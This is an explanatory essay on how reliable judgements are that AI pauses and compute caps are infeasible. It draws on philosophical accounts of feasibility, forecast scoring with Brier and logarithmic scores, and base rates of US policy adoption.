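# How reliable are judgements that radical AI governance proposals are infeasible?

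## The proposals and the claim that they cannot happen

A feasibility verdict is a claim about whether governments or companies can adopt a proposal or make it work. Politicians, company heads and researchers have made many such claims about two proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), the AI pause and the compute cap. An AI pause is a halt, for a set time or until a condition is met, to training AI models more capable than existing ones. A compute cap is a legal limit on the processing power used in a training run, or on the number of chips one actor may hold. Calls for a pause have circulated widely since an open letter in March 2023, and so has the reply that a pause cannot happen. Whether a pause or a cap would be good is a separate question, since a person can think a pause is desirable but infeasible.

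### The proposals, from modest to ambitious

Developers train an AI model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. The first stage, pretraining, takes the most time and money. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

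The least ambitious proposal is for one such company to wait, which it can do without anyone else's consent. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put off pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and was expected to make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

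Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, sets out what a pause by all leading developers would require. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

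A slowdown is weaker than a pause, so agreement to slow down does not count as agreement to pause. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow its improvement of its models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" automated AI development. Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car (quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

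National laws are the next step up, and they need a threshold that an inspector can check. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so drafters have turned to compute, the processing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need more than 120 years to do the work behind DeepSeek-R1. Developers finish in weeks or months by running thousands of chips at once.

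One proposal for a national limit is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version a day later. The House bill covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Besides this temporary pause, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out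 the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Some proposed national limits are narrower. The Frontier Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026 with four cosponsors, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict one company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Sanders had taken a different approach in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office described the moratorium as a "reasonable pause" in AI development.

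An international agreement with a compute cap is at the top of the scale. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap is a tenth of the threshold in the House bill, so a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal under the treaty but fall outside the American pause. Amodei ranks milder international agreements by difficulty, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder. The hardest of the three would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement,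 the process in which AI systems develop their own improved successors.

Chips are the usual point of control in these schemes because they are physical, scarce and hard to make, whereas algorithms and data sets are easy to copy. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can locate and monitor the thousands of expensive, specialised chips that a frontier training run requires. The supply chain is also narrow. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, in which the campaign group PauseAI argues for its own demand, says that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, only TSMC can manufacture the most advanced chips, and only Nvidia designs the most advanced AI processors. The claim about Nvidia is too strong, since Google trains its models on processors of its own design, but a regulator would still have few firms to deal with. Controlling chips is not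 enough on its own, because better algorithms allow the same amount of compute to produce a more capable model each year, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict some research.

### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Someone who calls one of these proposals infeasible may mean that nobody can build or verify the arrangement, that those with the power to adopt it will refuse, or that it would fail once in force. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person may hold one and reject the others.

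Anthropic's doubts about a joint pause are mainly about verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Favaro and Clark argue that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that the inputs have many innocent uses, and that anyone who continued in secret could gain the lead. They don't call verification impossible, and they cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, as a success. But they worry that such regimes took decades to build, and they expect to have less time with AI. Their objection is therefore about time, and new technical work could overturn it. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about verification because large clusters of chips are conspicuous, but they also warn that the chance may pass, since the hardware spreads more widely the longer governments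 wait.

A claim that a proposal will not be adopted rests on the interests and numbers of the people who would vote on it. When Sanders and Casar presented their bill, the Associated Press judged that it "faces long odds" because Republicans controlled Congress and lawmakers had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, carried by Boston 25 News). Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), however, reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the arms treaties of the Cold War.

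One stated reason for the "long odds", Republican control of Congress, may soon no longer apply. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. If so, Republican control will end when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, little more than three months after the "long odds" report. Other reasons remain. Many Democrats have not endorsed the bill, both versions were still in committee, and President Donald Trump, who could veto it, has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax". Still, a verdict on adoption can depend heavily on its date, even when its wording suggests something permanent.

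Someone can believe that a proposal would be easy to adopt but would fail once in force. Favaro and Clark call a pause by a single laboratory "achievable immediately" but of little use, since it would mostly change who is in front. Scher and colleagues apply the argument to whole countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might hold for a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. PauseAI, however, contends that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough to halt cutting-edge development for now, because China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind". The disagreement is largely about the length of the American lead. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to twelve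 months, which is much closer to the estimate by Scher and colleagues than to PauseAI's view.

More ambitious proposals tend to be more feasible in one of these senses and less feasible in another. One company can delay its own training tomorrow, but its rivals can cancel most of the effect. A treaty that binds every country would prevent this, but it needs the consent of governments that distrust each other and inspection methods that are still immature. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect now, but they concede that the political will to do so does not exist.

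### The Overton window, and why verdicts matter

The standard model of what is politically possible is the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can back without serious political damage to themselves. Joseph Overton, a researcher at the Mackinac Center, an American think tank that promotes free markets, proposed it in the mid-1990s. According to the center, politicians generally pursue only policies that society widely accepts as legitimate, and they risk losing support if they champion others. The window can move, widen or shrink. A politician can shift it by endorsing a policy outside it, but this is rare, and the center warns that most who try can expect a hard re-election campaign.

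The window may have begun to move on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. But the edges of the window are hard to locate. PauseAI cites polls in which almost 70 per cent of respondents support a pause and more than 60 per cent support a treaty against artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at a human level across the board. A pause would already lie inside the window if public acceptance alone set it, but polls may be a poor guide to how people will vote, and politicians also face pressure from donors and party leaders. Even a policy that becomes respectable may still be voted down. The window also concerns only adoption, not enforcement, and public support does not make a training run any easier to detect.

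Overton meant the idea to explain what think tanks are for. According to Rebecca Brown's summary on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, he reasoned that there is little point in pressing for policies the public finds unacceptable, because almost no politician will support them, and that effort is better spent on shifting the debate. The Mackinac Center describes the work of think tanks as making the case for policies that politicians are afraid to discuss.

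Judgements of infeasibility influence whether that work gets done. Researchers, funders and officials have limited time and money, which they spend on options they expect somebody to use. A funder who accepts that no one can verify a pause has no reason to fund research on verification, and officials who accept that no legislature will pass a cap have no reason to draft one. When a government later considers its options, the proposal is not among them. PauseAI fears that this pessimism is self-fulfilling. Anthropic took its own doubts as a reason to do the research, and plans to help develop systems that developers could use to check on one another. Scher and colleagues wrote a full treaty that they do not expect anyone to sign soon, so that a text would exist if world leaders came to want one.

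Ignoring the verdict would also be a mistake if it is right, because every month that a legislator's staff spends on a superintelligence ban is a month they could have spent on something like the Frontier Act, which might pass. The people who allocate this effort have to decide before the outcome is known, and they usually have little to go on beyond the opinions of people who know the field. When such a person says that a proposal cannot happen, how much should that change our estimate of its chances?

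## What a verdict of infeasibility says and how to score it

How much a verdict should change our estimate depends first on what the speaker means by "infeasible". If the speaker means that nobody will adopt a proposal, that is a claim about probability, and events can support it or count against it. Many philosophers instead use the word to mean that people could not achieve the proposal even if they tried. In that sense, a proposal can be feasible even if almost nobody expects it to happen.

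Policy analysts ran into this ambiguity early. In *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, written for the American research institute RAND, Dror (1969) gave three interdependent definitions. For an actor, such as a minister or a trade union, political feasibility is the ability to influence policies and carry them out. For a policy, it is a probability distribution. For a whole situation, it is the range of policies open, which changes over time. Dror wrote that feasibility depends on the capacities and intentions of the main actors, public opinion, and the rules under which the actors deal with one another, among other things. He proposed estimating it with the Delphi method, a structured survey of experts. The term still stayed vague. *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975) calls a proposal feasible if it satisfies all relevant constraints, but people who call a proposal politically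 infeasible often cannot point to the constraint it breaks, as an engineer or an economist can.

### Hard and soft constraints

Philosophers have since tried to say which constraints matter and how. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, treat feasibility as a relation between agents, their actions and the outcomes they want, in a particular historical setting. They propose a categorical test to rule proposals out and a comparative test to rank them.

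The categorical test uses hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature. For example, a policy of paying every citizen more than the average national income is logically impossible. The comparative test uses soft constraints, such as economic systems, political institutions and culture, which make success less likely but don't rule it out. A government can attempt socialist reforms in a capitalist country, for example, but it should expect more resistance than elsewhere.

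Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes both tests as formulas. Let O be an outcome and A an action open to some agent, and let P(O | A) be the probability of the outcome given the action. Then:

- O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one available action A.
- The degree to which O is feasible is P(O | A) for whichever available action gives O the best chance.

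Lawford-Smith's example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon rot. A fruit-pickers' union can almost certainly bring in the harvest, and a lone picker almost certainly cannot. But unless we put the lone picker's chance at exactly zero, both cases pass a yes-or-no test of feasibility and differ only in how feasible they are. The same is true of most political proposals. No law of physics or logic forbids an AI pause or a compute cap, so a verdict of infeasibility that rested on such laws would be wrong. She concludes that degree of feasibility is the more useful notion in politics.

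Some hard constraints are temporary. A person who speaks only English cannot hold a conversation in Portuguese today, but she could in two years if she took a class. A claim of infeasibility should therefore specify the period it covers. If no inspector can yet detect a secret training run, that is a hard constraint on any agreement that depends on detecting one, but it may not be a constraint in ten years.

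A claim about feasibility must also specify an agent. Lawford-Smith counts other people's motives among the soft constraints on what an agent can achieve, but she leaves out the agent's own motives to avoid excusing people from a duty merely because they would rather not perform it. So the same pause can be more feasible for one agent than for another. If Anthropic acts alone, the reluctance of its rivals and of the Chinese government counts against a joint pause. If the United States and China act together, their own reluctance no longer counts, and the remaining obstacles are mostly cheating and the behaviour of other countries. But the two countries must be able to act as one agent, and Lawford-Smith does not treat a crowd as an agent unless its members have some procedure for making decisions as a group. She therefore resists calling the end of global poverty feasible, although it is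 possible, because each country's contribution depends on the others' choices.

### The chance of success given a serious attempt

Her formulas belong to a family called the conditional probability account, which Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2007. On their version, an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to achieve it by trying. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood explains why an outcome's feasibility is not just its probability. David Estlund had pointed out that you could easily dance like a chicken in front of your boss, though you almost certainly never will. The dance is feasible even though it is very improbable. Southwood's political example is the Australian government, which could process refugees' claims on its own territory if it tried, but is strongly disposed not to try. By contrast, it could not eradicate recreational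 drugs however hard it tried.

The chance that a proposal succeeds if the relevant actors seriously try is its conditional feasibility. The chance that the proposal happens at all is usually much smaller. Suppose that the chance of a serious attempt to pass a law in the next few years is 5 per cent, that such an attempt would succeed 40 per cent of the time, and that the law cannot pass without one. The chance of adoption is then

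0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02,

or 2 per cent. An expert who says "it will not happen" is very probably right. An expert who says "it cannot be done" is wrong on the conditional account, because a 40 per cent chance of success is better than many campaigns ever have.

Two proposals can have the same 2 per cent chance of adoption for different reasons. One might have a 5 per cent chance of a serious attempt and a 40 per cent chance of success in that attempt, while the other has a 50 per cent chance of an attempt and a 4 per cent chance of success. A campaign that raised the chance of an attempt to 50 per cent would raise the first proposal's chance of adoption to 20 per cent. Even a guaranteed attempt would raise the second's to only 4 per cent. A funder who hears only "2 per cent" cannot tell whether to pay for persuasion, for a better draft of the law, or for neither.

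Conditional feasibility is harder to estimate than the multiplication implies. The record contains only the attempts that politicians chose to make, and they tend to act when they expect to win. If 40 per cent of past attempts succeeded, one that campaigners forced at a worse moment would probably have a lower chance. A "serious" attempt also has to be defined in advance, for example by a committee vote or the backing of a party's leaders, because otherwise a supporter can dismiss any failure as not a serious attempt.

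### Whether unwillingness is a kind of inability

Estlund (2021) defends the distinction between "will not" and "cannot", arguing that a society is not unable to do something just because it will not do it. He says people commonly make this mistake when they decide that no society is likely ever to live up to a demanding theory of justice, and reject the theory because nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. In a reply to the political philosopher David Wiens, Estlund allows that people may be so selfish or partial that they "can't bring themselves" to make an effort, but he denies that they are therefore unable to make it.

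His argument matters for AI policy because the people who call a proposal infeasible are sometimes the people whose consent it needs. A legislature that does not want a compute cap may still have the power to pass one. When a legislator there calls the cap infeasible, they may be describing their own intentions rather than an outside obstacle. The statement can still be an excellent forecast, since few people know better how a legislator will vote. But it gives no reason to think that the cap would fail if its opponents changed their minds.

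Other philosophers think Estlund's line is too sharp. Southwood and Pablo Gilabert imagine that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that a stranger is drowning in water containing harmless jellyfish. Phelps would easily save the stranger if he tried, so the conditional account implies that the rescue is feasible for him. But his phobia prevents him from trying, and many people would say that the rescue is not feasible. Southwood treats this as a counterexample, though he notes that some defenders of the account, including Lawford-Smith, accept that the rescue is feasible.

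Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, gives a political example that doesn't involve a phobia. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, even well-meaning agents may hold back out of reasonable caution. He suggests that international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. Anthropic's doubts about a joint pause are of this kind. Its unwillingness to stop alone is real, but better inspection could remove it.

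Wiens therefore counts motivation as a constraint alongside money, technology and institutions. He starts from the production possibility frontier, which in economics marks the combinations of goods that a country can produce with its labour, capital and materials. His feasibility frontier marks the states of affairs that people can bring about with all the resources they have or could obtain, including their willingness to act. People can convert some resources into others. A government might increase willingness by putting institutional effort into changing incentives, but it can no longer use that effort elsewhere. Whatever lies beyond the frontier is infeasible, but something inside it may be infeasible for other reasons, so Wiens offers only a necessary condition for feasibility. He thinks his view is closer to ordinary speech. When a former Indian civil servant said that it was not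 feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, he meant that doing so with existing technology would harm growth too much, and nobody would have taken him to mean that the laws of nature forbade it.

That example comes close to another view, that a proposal is infeasible if people could achieve it only by sacrificing too much. Speakers do mix the question of whether something requires great sacrifice with the question of whether it is feasible, but Southwood rejects this view because the two questions seem to be different. We often have to consider an option that requires great sacrifice because the alternatives are worse, but there is no point in considering one that is truly infeasible.

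Southwood's own doubt about all these accounts is that each concerns what some agent can do, but many political changes are not brought about by any single agent. Democracy might come to Equatorial Guinea only through the slow evolution of its institutions, without any person or organisation having brought it about. The AI industry is not an agent either. Even if every company in it could stop training, it would not follow that they could all stop together.

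Prediction doesn't require settling this dispute. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that feasibility judgements serve several purposes, each of which depends on different facts. We should leave out mere unwillingness when deciding whether someone deserves blame, as Estlund does, but include it when deciding where to direct limited effort. Carey imagines campaigners against the death penalty who know that voters care more about its cost than about human dignity. The campaigners may blame voters for not voting on grounds of dignity, since they could, but a strategy that relied on their doing so would fail. A person planning a campaign needs the actual probability of success, including the probability that anyone tries. A test of whether verdicts predict policy has to use this same probability, and should score claims about conditional feasibility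 separately.

### From verdict to forecast

*"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"*, by Southwood and Wiens, argues that an outcome that depended on a fluke was not feasible beforehand, even though it happened. In an example of Estlund's that they cite, a person who draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack has not shown an ability to draw it. On this view, a verdict of infeasibility can be right even if the thing later happens. Southwood and Wiens therefore reject what they call the Appeal to History. Campaigners often make this argument when they say that the slave trade once seemed impossible to end but did end, so ending it must have been feasible all along, and the same may be true of their own cause. Southwood and Wiens do not claim that abolition was a fluke, only that the fact that it happened cannot show that it was feasible. To show that, one would have to study the conditions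 of the time and how the change came about.

If they are right, an expert can always defend a failed verdict by calling the outcome a fluke. Stating a probability removes this defence. A forecaster who gives 2 per cent to each of a hundred unrelated proposals expects about two to succeed. That figure already allows for flukes, so if fifteen succeed, the forecaster's estimates were too low.

A forecast that others can score has an event, a horizon (the date by which the event must happen), a probability and any condition that applies. A scorable version of the verdict "Congress will never ban large training runs" might be "The chance that a federal law forbidding training runs above 10²⁵ operations is in force by 31 December 2029 is 2 per cent", where the 2 per cent is invented. A conditional version might add "if a committee of either chamber approves such a bill before the end of 2028",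 and its probability would likely be higher.

The event needs the most careful definition, because people reject proposals that differ from the one being made. Southwood calls this substantive slippage. For instance, someone judges a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they have shown only that a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices is infeasible. Similarly, a person who calls an AI pause infeasible may be picturing a permanent halt in every country. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would satisfy the event "a leading developer postpones a training run", but not the event "all leading developers stop". The definition must also specify whether a law counts when the legislature passes it, when it takes effect or only when companies obey it.

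A condition makes a forecast more informative but harder to test, because nobody can score the forecast if the condition is not met. If a serious attempt has a 5 per cent chance of happening, about 190 of every 200 forecasts that depend on one would never be scored. An expert can therefore hold firm opinions for a whole career about what would happen "if they tried" and rarely find out whether those opinions are right.

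Ordinary phrases express probability too vaguely. The Associated Press judged that the Sanders and Casar bill faced "long odds", which one reader may take to mean 1 per cent and another 15. Both readers could claim to have been right whatever happened to the bill.

Whether a verdict of infeasibility is likely to be right depends heavily on the time horizon. Suppose that a proposal has a constant 3 per cent chance of adoption in each year in which it has not yet passed. The chance that it has still not passed after n years is 0.97ⁿ, which is about 0.91 after three years, 0.74 after ten and 0.40 after thirty. The prediction "it will not happen" is therefore likely to be right over three years, but beyond about 23 years it is more likely to be wrong. A sceptic and an enthusiast may agree on the 3 per cent and disagree only because the sceptic is thinking of the current Congress and the enthusiast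 of a lifetime.

A constant rate is a simplification, because elections, accidents and wars can sharply raise or lower the chance of adoption. A forecaster who expects such changes can give each year its own probability and multiply together the yearly chances that the proposal is not adopted. Nobody can score "never" without a date, because the only event that could settle it is adoption, which would prove it wrong.

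### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

We can learn little about a forecaster from a single forecast of 2 per cent, whether or not the event happens. With many forecasts, we can measure calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 30 per cent of the events they give a 30 per cent chance do happen. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A weather forecaster who announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated over the year but would show no discrimination, so the forecasts would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

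Verdicts of infeasibility can look accurate even if they don't distinguish the proposals governments will adopt from those they won't. Suppose governments adopt 10 of 200 ambitious proposals by the end of the forecast period, a rate of 5 per cent assumed for illustration. A blanket sceptic who gives every proposal a 0 per cent chance is right in 190 cases, or 95 per cent. A selective forecaster gives 30 per cent to 20 proposals, of which governments adopt 8, and 1 per cent to the other 180, of which they adopt 2. If we count any forecast below 50 per cent as a "no", she also predicts "no" every time and is right in the same 95 per cent of cases, even though her forecasts separated the more likely proposals from the less likely ones.

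The Brier score can. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each case, take the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. The blanket sceptic has an error of 1 in ten cases and of 0 in the rest:

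(10 × 1² + 190 × 0²) ÷ 200 = 0.050.

For the selective forecaster, the 20 proposals at 30 per cent contribute 8 × 0.7² + 12 × 0.3² = 5.00, and the 180 at 1 per cent contribute 2 × 0.99² + 178 × 0.01² ≈ 1.98. Her score is

(5.00 + 1.98) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.035.

The fair comparison for both scores is with a forecaster who knows only the overall rate. Such a forecaster would give all 200 proposals 5 per cent and score 0.0475. The blanket sceptic does slightly worse than that, and the selective forecaster does about a quarter better. Both also beat the 0.25 that a person would get by answering 50 per cent every time, but almost any low forecast does that when events are rare.

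Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows why. The score equals 0.0475, which is the score for knowing only the overall rate, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The penalty is the average squared gap between the probabilities stated and the frequencies observed. The credit is the average squared gap between the frequency in each of the forecaster's groups and the overall rate. The blanket sceptic scores 0.0475 + 0.0025 − 0 = 0.0500, and the selective forecaster scores 0.0475 + 0.0010 − 0.0136 = 0.0349. Her calibration is imperfect, since governments adopted 40 per cent of the proposals to which she gave 30 per cent, but this adds only 0.0010 to her score. Nearly all her advantage comes from identifying 20 proposals that governments were much more likely to adopt than the rest.

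Her selection also makes her useful. A foundation with money to develop 20 proposals could follow her list and support 8 of the 10 that governments later adopted. If it chose 20 at random, it could expect to support only one of those 10. The blanket sceptic would advise it to support no proposals.

When few proposals are adopted, a handful of outcomes can change such results substantially. If 4 of her 8 successes had fallen among the 180 proposals she thought hopeless, her score would have been 0.046, barely better than the score for giving every proposal a 5 per cent chance. A fair test of an expert's judgement about radical proposals therefore needs many proposals or a long wait.

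### What "impossible" costs

The Brier score penalises forecasters who wrongly say "impossible" only slightly more than those who wrongly say "very unlikely". The penalty is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, so it can never exceed 1. If something happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance receives a penalty of about 0.98, and one who gave it no chance receives a penalty of 1.

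The logarithmic score works differently. It takes the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened and uses the negative of its natural logarithm as the penalty. Again, lower is better. These are the penalties when governments adopt a proposal after all:

| Probability given to adoption | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
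| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Each time the forecaster divides the probability by ten, the penalty rises by another 2.3, so it has no upper limit, and at zero it is infinite. This is because the probability a forecaster gave to a series of outcomes is the product of the probabilities given to each in turn, which the logarithmic score turns into a sum. One zero makes the whole product zero, however good the other forecasts were. Under the ordinary rules of probability, no later evidence could raise an estimate of 0 per cent.

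Under both scores, forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. The scores differ in how heavily they penalise a small departure from that probability. If a proposal has a true chance of 1 per cent and an expert says 0, the expert's expected Brier score is worse by only 0.0001. The error may also stay hidden for a long time. Among 100 independent proposals with a 1 per cent chance each, there is a 37 per cent chance that governments adopt none, which would give an expert who called them all impossible a perfect record under either score.

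Few people who call a policy impossible mean that its probability is exactly zero, so an infinite penalty would be harsh. A scorer can instead read the word as some small probability, but the probability chosen affects the result. The blanket sceptic's average logarithmic score over the 200 proposals is 0.24 if "impossible" means 1 per cent and 0.35 if it means 0.1 per cent. A uniform forecast of 5 per cent scores 0.20, and the selective forecaster scores 0.12.

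## How often policies are adopted and how well experts foresee it

We need a base rate to judge whether a forecaster who keeps saying "no" has any skill. The base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened, and the cases we treat as comparable are the reference class. For policy proposals, defensible reference classes give base rates from about 1 per cent to almost 50 per cent.

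### Bills, polls and state laws

Bills in the US Congress have the lowest adoption rate. Members introduced 19,316 bills in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2024), according to Rogers (2025). The legislation tracker Legis1 counts 274 that became law, or about 1.4 per cent. Rogers gives a success rate of 3.3 per cent because he counts 636 bills as passed, but more than half of those never became law.

Those two years were unusually bad. The parties split control of the two chambers, House Republicans removed their own speaker, and fewer bills became law than in any Congress since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). Gigafact puts the average share of bills that became law at 3.6 per cent for the ten Congresses before 2019. A letter in The Washington Times, using records from the tracking site GovTrack, gives an average of 5.8 per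 cent over 26 Congresses and a maximum of 9 per cent. According to the letter, the share hardly changed when one party held the presidency and both chambers, although members introduced more bills and nearly 100 more became law.

These percentages are a poor guide to any one serious proposal's chances. Members introduce many bills only to make a point, and they often introduce the same bill in both chambers, as Sanders and Casar did with their superintelligence ban. Congress also passes the text of some failed bills inside larger laws, which a simple count misses. But some of the bills that pass only rename public buildings.

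Proposals that pollsters choose to ask about are adopted far more often. For *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US policy, and checked whether each change took place within four years. The government adopted 11 per cent of the changes that fewer than one in ten respondents favoured, and 60 per cent of those that at least nine in ten favoured. It adopted only 48 per cent of the 240 proposals with at least 80 per cent support. Gilens calls this a bias towards the status quo. Opponents of a new law have several chances to stop it, because it may need approval from subcommittees in both chambers, a majority of the House and enough senators to overcome a filibuster.

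Gilens fitted a logistic regression to these cases. If s is the share of the public in favour and p is the probability of adoption within four years, his estimate is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.85 + 0.41 × ln(s / (1 − s)).

This gives an adoption rate of 19 per cent for policies with 20 per cent support, 30 per cent for those with 50 per cent support and 43 per cent for those with 80 per cent support. PauseAI cites polls showing almost 70 per cent support for an AI pause, and at that level the same calculation gives 38 per cent.

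That figure is surely much too high for a pause. Pollsters mostly ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing, and many of these are small. Gilens's questions include ones about selling AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia and giving El Salvador $136 million in military aid. A pause would need a new law, people to enforce it, and the cooperation or defeat of a rich industry. Public support is also weaker evidence that a policy will be adopted when the well-off disagree. On questions where the poorest and richest tenths of Americans differed by more than 10 percentage points, Gilens found that adoption was still related to the preferences of the rich but not to those of the poor.

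A third reference class consists of policies that at least one American state has already tried. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, found that 81 of 170 such policies (48 per cent) later became national policy through an act of Congress, a federal court ruling or a president's order. This rate, too, probably overstates the average idea's chances. Connor and Clauset took their policies from earlier research on how laws spread, and scholars have little reason to track a law that one state passed and everyone else ignored.

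They then tried to predict which policies would succeed. They gave two statistical models 40 facts about each policy, such as its subject, the period when it began, and the wealth, politics and region of the first states to adopt it. The models were right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for answering "no" for every policy. The number of states that acted before the national government was no easier to predict. It averaged about 25, which matches a common rule of thumb that Washington follows once half the states have moved, but individual policies were spread across almost the whole range from 1 to 49. Nearly as many policies went national after fewer than 13 or more than 37 states had acted as after a number in between.

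Connor and Clauset had more success with timing. They assumed that the number of states with a policy follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. From the dates on which the first five states legalised same-sex marriage, their model gave a 39 per cent chance that national legalisation would come within two years of 2015, the year in which the Supreme Court ordered it. However, the model cannot be used to check a claim that a policy will never be adopted, because it assumes that every policy eventually becomes national. It draws the number of states required from policies that did become national, although 52 per cent of the policies in the data had not. In 2018 the same method gave 2023 as the median year for national legalisation of recreational marijuana, which had not happened by the end of that year. This is only weak evidence against the method, since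 a median date implies an even chance of legalisation coming later.

### Long stability and sudden jumps

A smooth curve also fits badly when states act in bunches. In 1994, one state passed a "stand your ground" law, which removes the duty to retreat before using force in self-defence. The next did so in 2005, and a large group followed in 2006. Fifteen states passed controls on methamphetamine ingredients in late 2005, a few months before Congress did.

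The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy normally stays stable for long periods, with rare large jumps. They borrowed the name of their theory, punctuated equilibrium, from palaeontologists who thought that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

In their explanation, a government's leaders can attend to only a few of its thousands of issues at once, so they leave the rest to the committees, agencies and interest groups that specialise in them. The specialists on an issue mostly see it the same way and make small adjustments. Outside pressure can build for years with little effect, because a large change has to get past many people who can block it. Then an accident, a scandal or a new way of describing the issue draws in people who had ignored it. Critics take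 their case to a different committee, a court or a state government, and the specialists lose control. Politicians who had avoided the issue now want credit for acting on it.

One of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases is civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s most Americans heard it described as a symbol of progress, and a small circle of officials and companies controlled policy. By the end of the 1970s critics had taken the dispute to the courts, Congress and state regulators, and utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

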